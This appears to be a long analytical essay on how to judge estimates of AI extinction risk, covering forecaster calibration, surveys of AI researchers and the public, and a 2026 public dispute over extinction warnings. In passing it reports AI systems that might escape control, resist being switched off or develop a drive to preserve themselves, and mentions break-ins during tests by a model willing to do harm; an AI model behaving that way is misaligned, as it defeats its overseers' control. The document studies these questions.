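If a forecaster gives 300 events a 1% chance each and none happens, we have good reason to think the forecaster is exaggerating. It would take about 30,000 events to catch a forecaster who says one in 10,000 when the true probability is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that we can't, in practice, use a track record to check extremely small probabilities. But the probabilities of AI catastrophe that people argue about are mostly 0.1% or more, and a few hundred or a few thousand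 suitable questions could show whether a forecaster habitually exaggerates at that level.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the log score encourages exaggeration. A forecaster who says 0% about something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so they think an uncertain forecaster should report the high end of their range. But as they say in a footnote, the best figure to report is the mean, which is also the right one to use in a decision.

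### From rare events to extinction

Even a perfect score on a thousand rare events might be only weak evidence that a person's forecast of extinction is accurate. A good forecaster can estimate the chance that a particular volcano will erupt next month by counting earlier eruptions and adjusting for recent signs. To estimate the chance that AI will cause extinction, the forecaster has to judge whether an argument about future machines is sound, which is a skill the volcano questions didn't test.

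Questions about AI would be a closer match, but they are unlikely to be independent. A thousand forecasts about whether particular systems will escape control this year might all depend on one fact, such as whether a common training method produces reliable behaviour. A forecaster who was right about that fact would seem to have been right a thousand times. The calculation for F and G needs separate pieces of evidence, and the thousand forecasts would amount to closer to one piece.

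The questions would also cover only systems weaker than the ones that worry people. A forecaster could build an excellent record by predicting "no disaster" for each of these, then be wrong about the first system able to outwit its overseers.

In the tournament, people's short-range accuracy had almost no connection with their views on long-term risk, but 38 questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill at forecasting rare events. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will be some evidence of who understood the pace of AI better, though someone could be right about this question and still be badly wrong about extinction.

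## What surveys of researchers and the public show

The forecasting exercises paid small groups to think about AI for weeks or months. Surveys reach thousands of people, who may spend less than a minute on each question. Their answers are a poor measure of the danger, but they can show how many people dismiss it and whether AI researchers do too.

Two of the largest surveys of AI researchers seem to disagree about catastrophic risk from AI. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers answered questions from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar at 5%. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers what worried them most about AI, and only about 3% named existential risk. Headline writers simplified the first result to a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity, while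 the UCL team presented the second as a corrective to such talk.

### Two ways of asking

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. It offered to pay them, and 15% took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the results. Each participant answered one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

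| What is the chance that ... | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI causes it? | 5% | 47% |
| AI causes it because humans can't control AI? | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes it within 100 years? | 5% | 41% |

All respondents also judged how good or bad the long-run outcome would be if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate for the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was again 5%. About two-thirds of the researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

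*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a UCL survey that used no probabilities. The researchers emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies, or about 4.3% of the number emailed. The response rate they give, 7.6%, is higher because it counts everyone who started the survey.

The survey team hand-sorted 3,718 written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

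Even the most common worry therefore came up in only about one answer in ten, which makes 3.4% look less negligible. That figure also depends on how the team sorted answers into categories. Another 4.0% of answers were placed under "alignment and control", and a reply that AGI was approaching but "we are not ready in terms of safety" was placed under "safety". In Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the person who sorted most of the answers acknowledges that this took subjective judgment, and that more people worried about control or alignment than about existential risk by name. Some answers may belong to both categories, so together they cover at most 7.4% of answers, which is still a small minority.

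### A 5% risk and a bigger worry

A researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about fake news, which is already here. Similarly, a homeowner may think there is a 5% chance that the house will burn down one day and still worry more about the mortgage.

In the AI Impacts survey, about half the participants rated how much concern eleven possible problems deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh. If UCL had asked these researchers its question, many of them would probably have named misinformation too.

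But this doesn't remove all the tension. Between 38% and 51% of AI Impacts' participants, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. It is odd to worry more about something else if you believe there is a one-in-ten chance that humanity will die out or lose control of its future. Some participants may have been thinking of a distant century, since two of the four questions set no deadline and a third asked only about the long run. Others may have given a number they would not have stood by after more thought. And some may believe their number but leave the problem to colleagues, which would mean dismissing in practice a danger they believe is real.

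O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers and researchers should work on risks that already concern people "rather than speculating on future potential risks". The 3% figure only weakly supports this advice. O'Donovan and colleagues asked each researcher for one worry, so someone slightly more worried about misinformation than extinction would have been counted only under misinformation. People can also want work done on a danger that isn't their greatest fear. In the AI Impacts survey, 70% of respondents thought society should give more priority to AI safety research, up from 49% in 2016.

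The other categories aren't all minor or short-term problems either. "Malicious use" could include a terrorist using AI to design a virus, which might kill far more people than most accidents the word "misuse" brings to mind. The UCL survey does show that few researchers think first of a machine that escapes human control.

### Who took part

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects objections to the AI Impacts survey. Organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that takes the danger from AI very seriously, partly funded the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read the questions and declined to answer because he thought many of them took the "doomer" point of view. For some questions, participants had to assume that people will eventually build machines better than humans at everything.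 Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey included no explanation of how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the leading conferences on AI and ethics.

The assumption Dietterich complained about is in the question on long-run effects but not in the three direct questions about extinction, whose medians were just as high. His refusal to take part is a bigger problem for the survey, because if many sceptics dropped out after seeing the questions, the participants would be more worried than the profession as a whole.

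AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that about 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and that 95% of those who started reached the end. Its best evidence is that the median was also 5% among participants who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Such people are unlikely to have joined out of fear of AI.

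This shows that a group of committed worriers didn't produce the result by themselves. But people who have thought little about a subject may still differ from people who won't answer a survey about it, and 85% of those invited didn't take part. Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Of every 100 researchers invited, 15 answered. On the question that everyone received, 58% of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, which makes about 9 people. For half of all 100 to agree, about 41 of the 85 who didn't answer would have to think the same:

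(50 − 8.7) / 85 ≈ 49%

If 48% of non-participants, rather than 58%, put the chance at 5% or more, the true median would be a little below 5%, so a fairly small difference between participants and non-participants could change the headline figure. Only a very large difference would make that view rare. For just 10 researchers in 100 to hold it, all but one or two of the 85 non-participants would have to put the chance below 5%.

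AI Impacts found biases in both directions. Women were less likely to take part than men and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to take part, but they gave higher estimates of the danger.

The UCL survey has the same weakness to a greater degree because its response rate was lower and it offered no payment to attract people who weren't already interested. AI Impacts also objects that the UCL team reported no steps to reduce this bias and left out about 20% of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues say they kept only surveys from people who had ticked a consent box, and they accept that their participants are unlikely to be perfectly representative. They drew on a broader list of authors, including scientists who use AI as a tool in other fields and social scientists who study it. Their sample is therefore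 more representative of everyone who works with AI, but less so of the people who build the most advanced systems.

### How the wording changes the number

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the medians in the table are 10% for the narrower question and 5% for the broader one. Different people answered each question, but both groups were large random samples of the same population. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine, which would be consistent with Yudkowsky's chapter on biases.

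Researchers' forecasts of dates also depended heavily on the question. Those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave an even chance of this by 2047. Others, asked about every occupation instead, gave an even chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be about the same.

In the most extreme case, from 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public with university degrees for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning. Their median was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025).

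Someone who wants to ignore the danger could argue that the researchers' 5% just means "very unlikely". AI Impacts thinks this is improbable, because a person who believed the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1. The graduates are a counterexample, since their median was also 5% when they answered in percentages. AI Impacts argues more convincingly that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably come across other small probabilities, gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. Researchers are also more used to numbers than most graduates. Still, nobody seems to have given AI researchers the "1 in X" version, which would be an easy way to find out.

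Questions that don't ask for numbers avoid this problem, but respondents can interpret their wording differently. In a 2022 survey that Grace and colleagues cite, 36% of researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. One respondent might take "plausibly" to mean one chance in three, and another might take it to mean one in a thousand.

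The 5% figure is therefore too fragile to use in a cost-benefit calculation, but it is good enough to correct the claim people used to make that nobody who works on AI takes the danger seriously. Anyone who ignores the danger for that reason is relying on a false premise.

### Do people dismiss the danger because they haven't read about it?

In Field's survey, 42% thought AGI was too far away to worry about, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These add up to 119%, so at least 19% must have agreed with both. These respondents may have had other catastrophes in mind, or thought that worrying about AGI should be left to specialists.

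The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People in the other cluster saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself, and preferred to wait. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

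Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, in which case reading it should make sceptics more concerned. Field tested this by giving each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. The texts were also only a few pages long, which is too short to convey a whole literature.

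The sceptics in the 2023 forecasting project hardly changed their views after extended study, so unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain every case of scepticism. But most of them were skilled forecasters with settled opinions, and an AI engineer who had never heard the arguments might respond differently.

People who have read little about these risks don't always dismiss them. AI Impacts' participants who had barely thought about the question still gave a median estimate of 5%. Most respondents to Field's survey didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% had evidently arrived at the idea, or something close to it, since they expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself.

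Dismissal may come first instead, since few people study the literature on a problem they don't believe in. People who are already worried may also choose AI safety as a career and then learn its vocabulary. About a tenth of Field's respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. They knew the terms and strongly rejected the idea that the risks are overstated, so they must account for part of the link between knowledge and concern. The link was also modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so it statistically accounted for only about 5% of the variation in this opinion.

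On this evidence, ignorance probably explains less than the other two possibilities. Even so, the confidence of sceptics who haven't read the arguments is weak evidence about whether the arguments are good, as is the confidence of people who took up the subject because they were already frightened.

### Researchers and insiders since then

Both big surveys are now old for a field that moves this quickly. They predate the break-ins of 2026 and the agents that do hours of research on their own. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 and has said the results are coming soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel is more useful for recent views, though it includes many experts from outside AI.

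Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewers had invited 182 people, finding some by searching for papers on subjects like "intelligence explosion" and others through participants' suggestions. The result therefore doesn't show that 80% of all AI researchers hold this view.

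The interviews are more valuable for the reasons people gave. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that does AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen one objection after another proved wrong, and that their employers encouraged them to discuss such scenarios. An academic who raised them risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some participants also pointed out that academics who believe in these scenarios leave universities for the companies, and that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

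People in both groups are under some pressure to agree with their colleagues, so neither group's opinion is a neutral reading of the evidence. The academics' silence is especially hard to interpret, because people who fear ridicule for mentioning a danger will seem less worried than they are.

Selection bias is even stronger among AI safety leaders. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a meeting on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. People who thought the risk was one in a million are unlikely to have built careers around it, so the median does not show what experts in general think.

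Petitions have a similar limitation. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development if necessary. Several signatories hold very senior posts, including the chief scientist of OpenAI, which is strong evidence that concern has reached the top of the industry. But the list of signatures doesn't show what share of employees agree, because it doesn't record those who disagreed.

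In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents what rate of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 39% faster. Opinion may well have shifted over three years of rapid progress and several alarming incidents, but the surveys used different questions and samples, so we can't tell by how much from these figures. A researcher might also want to slow down because of concerns about jobs or cyberattacks while thinking extinction very unlikely.

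### The public

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll of American adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

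This doesn't mean that eight in ten expect AI to escape control. About as many wanted the government to protect workers, and a truck driver the reporters interviewed mainly feared losing his job to self-driving trucks. A survey that asked people to choose between priorities would be more informative. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances.

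Support for caution doesn't depend much on party. Ortutay and Sanders describe concern about the speed of development as bipartisan. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) finds the same majority for binding oversight across parties, age groups and genders, and 86% support for a guaranteed off switch. An off switch is easy to support, since it seems to have no drawbacks and few people would argue against one. The institute also campaigns on AI policy and chose the questions, which is a reason to treat its results with some caution, but they agree with those of pollsters who have no such interest.

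Concern about AI may vary with whether people have used it, though the evidence is old. In a 2023 Harvard and Harris poll of American voters, cited by Grace and colleagues, the third of respondents who had tried AI were generally less concerned than the rest. People who are less worried about AI may be more willing to try it. Grace and colleagues also found that the AI researchers they surveyed were about as concerned as the voters who had never used AI. If familiarity alone were reassuring, the researchers should have been the least concerned.

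Researchers differ from the public mainly in how much good they expect from AI. In the UCL survey, 9% of researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. But both groups most often picked disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime from a list of possible harms. These comparisons are rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and the public sample came only from Britain. A separate study that O'Donovan and colleagues describe found that 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. People who know more about AI seem to be more hopeful about it while still fearing its risks.

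### Educated people outside AI

The views of educated people in other fields are much less clear. The best information is about foreign policy and security experts, who have professional reasons to follow AI.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts how they expected AI to affect the world by 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that only 5% thought domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep up with AI. More than 70% said a serious accident was most likely to bring about change. Such an accident might kill a few hundred people or nobody at all, so these answers don't show how likely the experts think extinction is. Their main concerns included unemployment, the weakening of democracy, and AI companies gaining power over the governments that should supervise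 them.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority of the national security professionals surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of American leadership in AI. This more direct question is useful because it connects a belief about the danger with a decision, much like the break-even probability. However, the result doesn't show what either level was. Someone who would tolerate a risk of one in 10,000 would count towards the majority whether they thought the actual risk was one in 10,000 or 30%.

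The people in this survey had also thought about AI far more than most professionals have. According to the full report, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), 93% of them had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The project had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Both facts make it risky to generalise from the answers to diplomats and officers who have never dealt with the subject, though neither makes the answers insincere.

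Good data are scarce for doctors, judges, teachers and engineers in other industries, and comparing people with and without degrees wouldn't fill the gap. Graduates differ from other people in age, income, politics and how often they use AI at work, any of which could affect their views of AI. The shift in the surveyed graduates' median estimate from 5% to 1 in 15 million also shows that many educated people have no stable estimate to report. Someone who has never considered the question has not formed a belief that the danger is negligible, even if they give a pollster a very low number.

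A better survey would ask the same random sample of graduates both AI Impacts' question and UCL's, with half answering in percentages and half in the form "1 in X". It would also ask whether they had heard the argument for danger and what they would give up to reduce the risk. The answers would separate people who have weighed the danger and rejected it from those who accept it and do nothing, and from the probably much larger number who have never thought about it.

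## The public dispute over AI extinction in autumn 2026

Many people who had never thought about AI causing human extinction heard about the idea in the second week of September 2026. On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Five days later, the first post had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026).

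Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake. His reason was that researchers who see the danger carry on because they fear a competitor will get there first.

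Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied within 90 minutes. He said Coxon was right and put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried, according to the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

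On 9 September, the Nobel Prize winner Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed "a not unreasonable estimate". Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the company's board the same day. He wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without better alignment, and that most people could then die. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Christiano had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe.

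People often treated these different claims as the same. Coxon mainly reported what his colleagues believed, while Hubinger gave his own probability. Christiano's forecast depended on people building superintelligence before they knew how to align it. The dates differed too. If Hubinger's risk were exactly 10% over ten years and equally high in each year, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would be about 4%. It would be lower if most of the danger came from later, more capable systems. So the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) could be right in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that nobody needs to worry about extinction by 2030, even if Hubinger is right about the decade.

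### The camps

McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices rather than two opposing sides. Even the people who fear extinction disagree about what to do. Coxon suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing that AI companies slow their most advanced research without halting training. The next day, he said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, thought Amodei's proposal didn't go nearly far enough.

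Others expect serious harm from AI but not extinction. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. But he wants a debate about cyberattacks on vital infrastructure and about biological dangers, and he thinks it would be harmful to drop the subject just because no such disaster has happened yet. Marcus also sees many real risks.

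Critics such as Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, want more focus on the harms AI already causes. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the warning nonsense, according to Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026). Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also rejected it.

### No proof and no remedy

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had offered neither evidence nor any idea of what to do. Coxon published no emails or screenshots and did not name a project to shut down or a leader who should resign. The journalist Taylor Lorenz feared that such vague warnings would lead to terrible policy.

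This is a fair reply to Coxon's charge that the companies behave irresponsibly, since anyone who accuses a company of negligence should say what it did. It is a weaker reply to the claim about extinction, because even emails showing that managers had ignored a warning sign could hardly show what a machine that doesn't exist yet will do.

Coxon did mention a remedy, the temporary ban, though he left a lot open, such as who would enforce it and when it would end. But a warning can be true even if it offers no remedy, just as a doctor can correctly diagnose a disease that nobody can cure. The lack of a remedy matters when people decide what to do, but it is sensible to look for one if nobody has tried hard to find it.

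According to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton researchers who had argued against basing policy on estimates of extinction risk, didn't respond directly to Hubinger's 10% but argued that safety can't depend on alignment alone. They recommended that companies also confine and monitor their systems in case alignment fails, that organisations use AI to detect and stop attacks by other AI, and that vital services plan how to recover from attacks that succeed.

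These measures would help most in disasters that leave people alive to repair the damage. A plan for restarting the power grid is no use after extinction, although it might stop a smaller disaster from growing. Using AI for defence also depends on the defenders being able to trust their own systems, so it could fail for the same reason alignment could.

### Distraction from present harms

Marcus wrote that constant talk of the end of the world had made the situation with AI worse. Swoboda and colleagues break the usual version of this complaint into four claims: that talk of extinction attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer those debates towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for machines that don't exist yet.

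Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any of the four. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives have been prominent in policy debates in many industries, and in tobacco and energy they typically played down the dangers. The researchers accept that some measures compete. Cleaning biased material out of training data, for example, might reduce a present harm without reducing the risk of extinction. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the danger from AI, but readers can check these arguments for themselves.

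The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the complaint in three online experiments published in 2025. They randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to different sets of headlines. Some people read that AI might cause a catastrophe, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction.

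In the experiments, more worry about one danger didn't mean less about the other. This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry to divide. But people can say they are "very worried" about both dangers, while a legislature has a limited number of days for hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. Reading a few headlines is also very different from living through weeks of coverage like that in September.

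Hoes and Gilardi didn't test what legislators, editors or funders do. One way to find out would be to count hearings and bills about present harms before and after September 2026. Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was gathering senators for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". The briefing may have taken time from a discussion of electricity bills, or interested some senators in AI for the first time.

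Even if talk of extinction did distract people, that would only be a reason to talk about it less, not to think it unlikely.

### Human failings as the real danger

Another popular argument accepts that AI could do terrible harm but attributes the danger to people. For example, someone who believes the hype might give an unreliable system control of a power station, or a terrorist might use AI to design a virus. Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument in steps. AI threatens humanity's existence only when people are careless, foolish or malicious. Guarding against those failings would therefore guard against the threat, and we have good reasons to guard against them anyway. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligent machine takes over.

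Much of this is right. In 2022, researchers showed that an AI system designed to find medicines could easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Human error also contributed to the break-ins during Anthropic's tests.

The argument's first step fails if "human failing" means something recognisable, such as laziness or malice, because a catastrophe might happen without any such failing. Several careful teams could each publish a discovery that is harmless alone but dangerous in combination with the others. A defender of the argument could count the failure to foresee the combination as a human failing, but then every disaster involving technology would be a human failing by definition, and the advice to guard against human failings would give engineers no practical guidance.

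People would have to study how an AI system might escape control to learn which failings matter, but under this argument that work is mostly unnecessary. Air-crash investigators look into both pilots' mistakes and metal fatigue, and studying one doesn't make it unnecessary to study the other. Setting up Anthropic's tests correctly would have prevented the break-ins, but it wouldn't have made the model less willing to do harm.

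### Many chances to intervene

Steven Pinker's advice not to build a doomsday computer is part of a wider argument that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. In 2023, Blake Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and computer chips, much as we need plants to make our oxygen, so it would try to keep us alive. They said it could do without us only in a fully automated economy, which is still far off. In 2016, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested that people would notice if an AI were trying to wipe them out and would turn off the computers. By 2023, he was warning of an existential risk from AI, though mainly because people might misuse it.

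AI's dependence on human workers protects people while it lasts, and it is one of the better reasons to doubt that AI will kill everyone in the next few years. It protects less against other kinds of existential catastrophe, because needing people to run power stations gives an AI a reason to keep some of them alive, but not to leave them in charge.

The September dispute is useful evidence about the earliest chance to intervene, which is the decision whether to build such a machine at all. Several people who thought it might kill everyone were still working at companies trying to build it. By Coxon's account, Anthropic's staff believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. Suppose five companies could build a dangerous system, and each has an 80% chance of deciding not to. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is

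0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

In reality, the five companies' decisions would affect one another. If one stopped, the others might follow or try to overtake it. A law or treaty could stop all five together. People who expect humanity to intervene in time should therefore want the inspectors, laws and agreements that would make this possible. If they do nothing because they expect intervention, they make it less likely.

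### Can anyone prove it wrong?

In 2023, the technology investor Marc Andreessen called the case for AI extinction risk unscientific. He asked what its testable hypothesis was and what would falsify it.

This is a good question to ask anyone who never gives a date or a probability, but some warnings do include dates. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, the Guardian's David Shariatmadari (2025) recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book, once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That prediction was falsifiable, and it turned out to be false. Critics may fairly count it against Yudkowsky's judgment, though Shariatmadari adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

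Hubinger's estimate also has a date, but survival until 2036 would hardly refute a 10% risk. Marcus's reassurance about 2030 is just as hard to test, because people could check it only if they survived.

The steps leading to extinction are easier to test than extinction itself. Researchers can test whether AI is speeding up AI research and whether systems resist being switched off. Andreessen's question is therefore most useful when people ask it about each step.

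### Hidden assumptions

Bareis and colleagues argued in 2025 that talk of existential risk from AI relies on hidden assumptions. Several replies to Coxon pointed to possible examples of these. Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard formula that multiplies hazard, exposure and vulnerability to get risk. The exposure is every human life, but he complains that nobody has said what the hazard is, because "AI" is too vague. He also finds it odd that Marks wrote of outcomes "similarly bad" to extinction, and asks what those could be.

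Philosophers have answers to that, such as a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Benthall's complaint about the hazard is more serious. A terrorist with an AI-designed virus and a machine that escapes control call for different precautions, and a single figure like 10% doesn't show how much of the risk comes from each. A vague description is a reason to ask for a clearer one, but it doesn't make either danger unlikely.

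Coxon told CNN that he was less afraid of present models than of AI that makes itself more intelligent. Lambert questioned a more important assumption, that this will happen quickly. He thinks people who expect it to underestimate human bottlenecks, such as the need for organisations to decide how to use their computers. He also expects AI to remain weak at intuition and creativity, so that self-improvement will be "lossy".

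A simple example shows how much depends on this. Suppose the first round of self-improvement makes an AI system one unit more capable, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The total gain can never exceed two units:

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

If the first round adds one unit and each later round adds 10% more than the one before, ten rounds add about 16 units, and the gains keep growing. The first round would add the same one unit if later gains were shrinking. Early signs that AI speeds up research therefore aren't enough to tell which case we are in, and researchers would need to measure whether the gains from each round are shrinking.

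Lambert's own view assumes that the bottlenecks will persist as AI takes over more of the work. He admits that insiders have repeatedly been right about AI's progress, and better at forecasting it than he was. He is correct that this doesn't make their next forecast true, but it should make him a little less sure of his own.

### Science fiction and religion

A day after his first reply, Newport (2026) wrote a second, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, in which he dismisses self-improving AI as a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s. James Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, had already compared *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to third-rate science fiction, though he thought Yudkowsky had been too influential to ignore.

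An idea's appearance in fiction is very weak evidence against it. The atomic bombs in H. G. Wells's novel became real, but nobody has built a time machine. Writers choose ideas because they make good stories, so readers need other evidence to judge whether an idea could become real. An idea's age doesn't help much either, since people dreamed of flying for centuries before anyone did it.

Newport has a better argument than the comparison with fiction. He says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible, and that making today's language models larger won't be nearly enough. If he is right, extinction within a decade is very unlikely. Researchers can learn more by watching whether progress stalls, and by late 2026 it had not stalled.

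The comparison with religion is mostly about the believers. Lambert says people at the leading AI companies, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their picture of technical progress. Belief in a coming catastrophe also gives people a mission and a community, as many religions do. This is a reason to check whether the group listens to doubters and admits its failed predictions. But campaigners against slavery also had a mission and a community, and their enthusiasm didn't show whether their claims about slavery were true.

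### Arguments about the speakers

Much of the September dispute was about the people who gave the warning. Axios reports that critics saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. A company may well profit if people believe its product is frighteningly powerful, but companies do not usually advertise by saying that their product may kill their customers and that they have no plan to prevent it. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, and Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) asks whether he will still feel that way once the sale has brought in billions.

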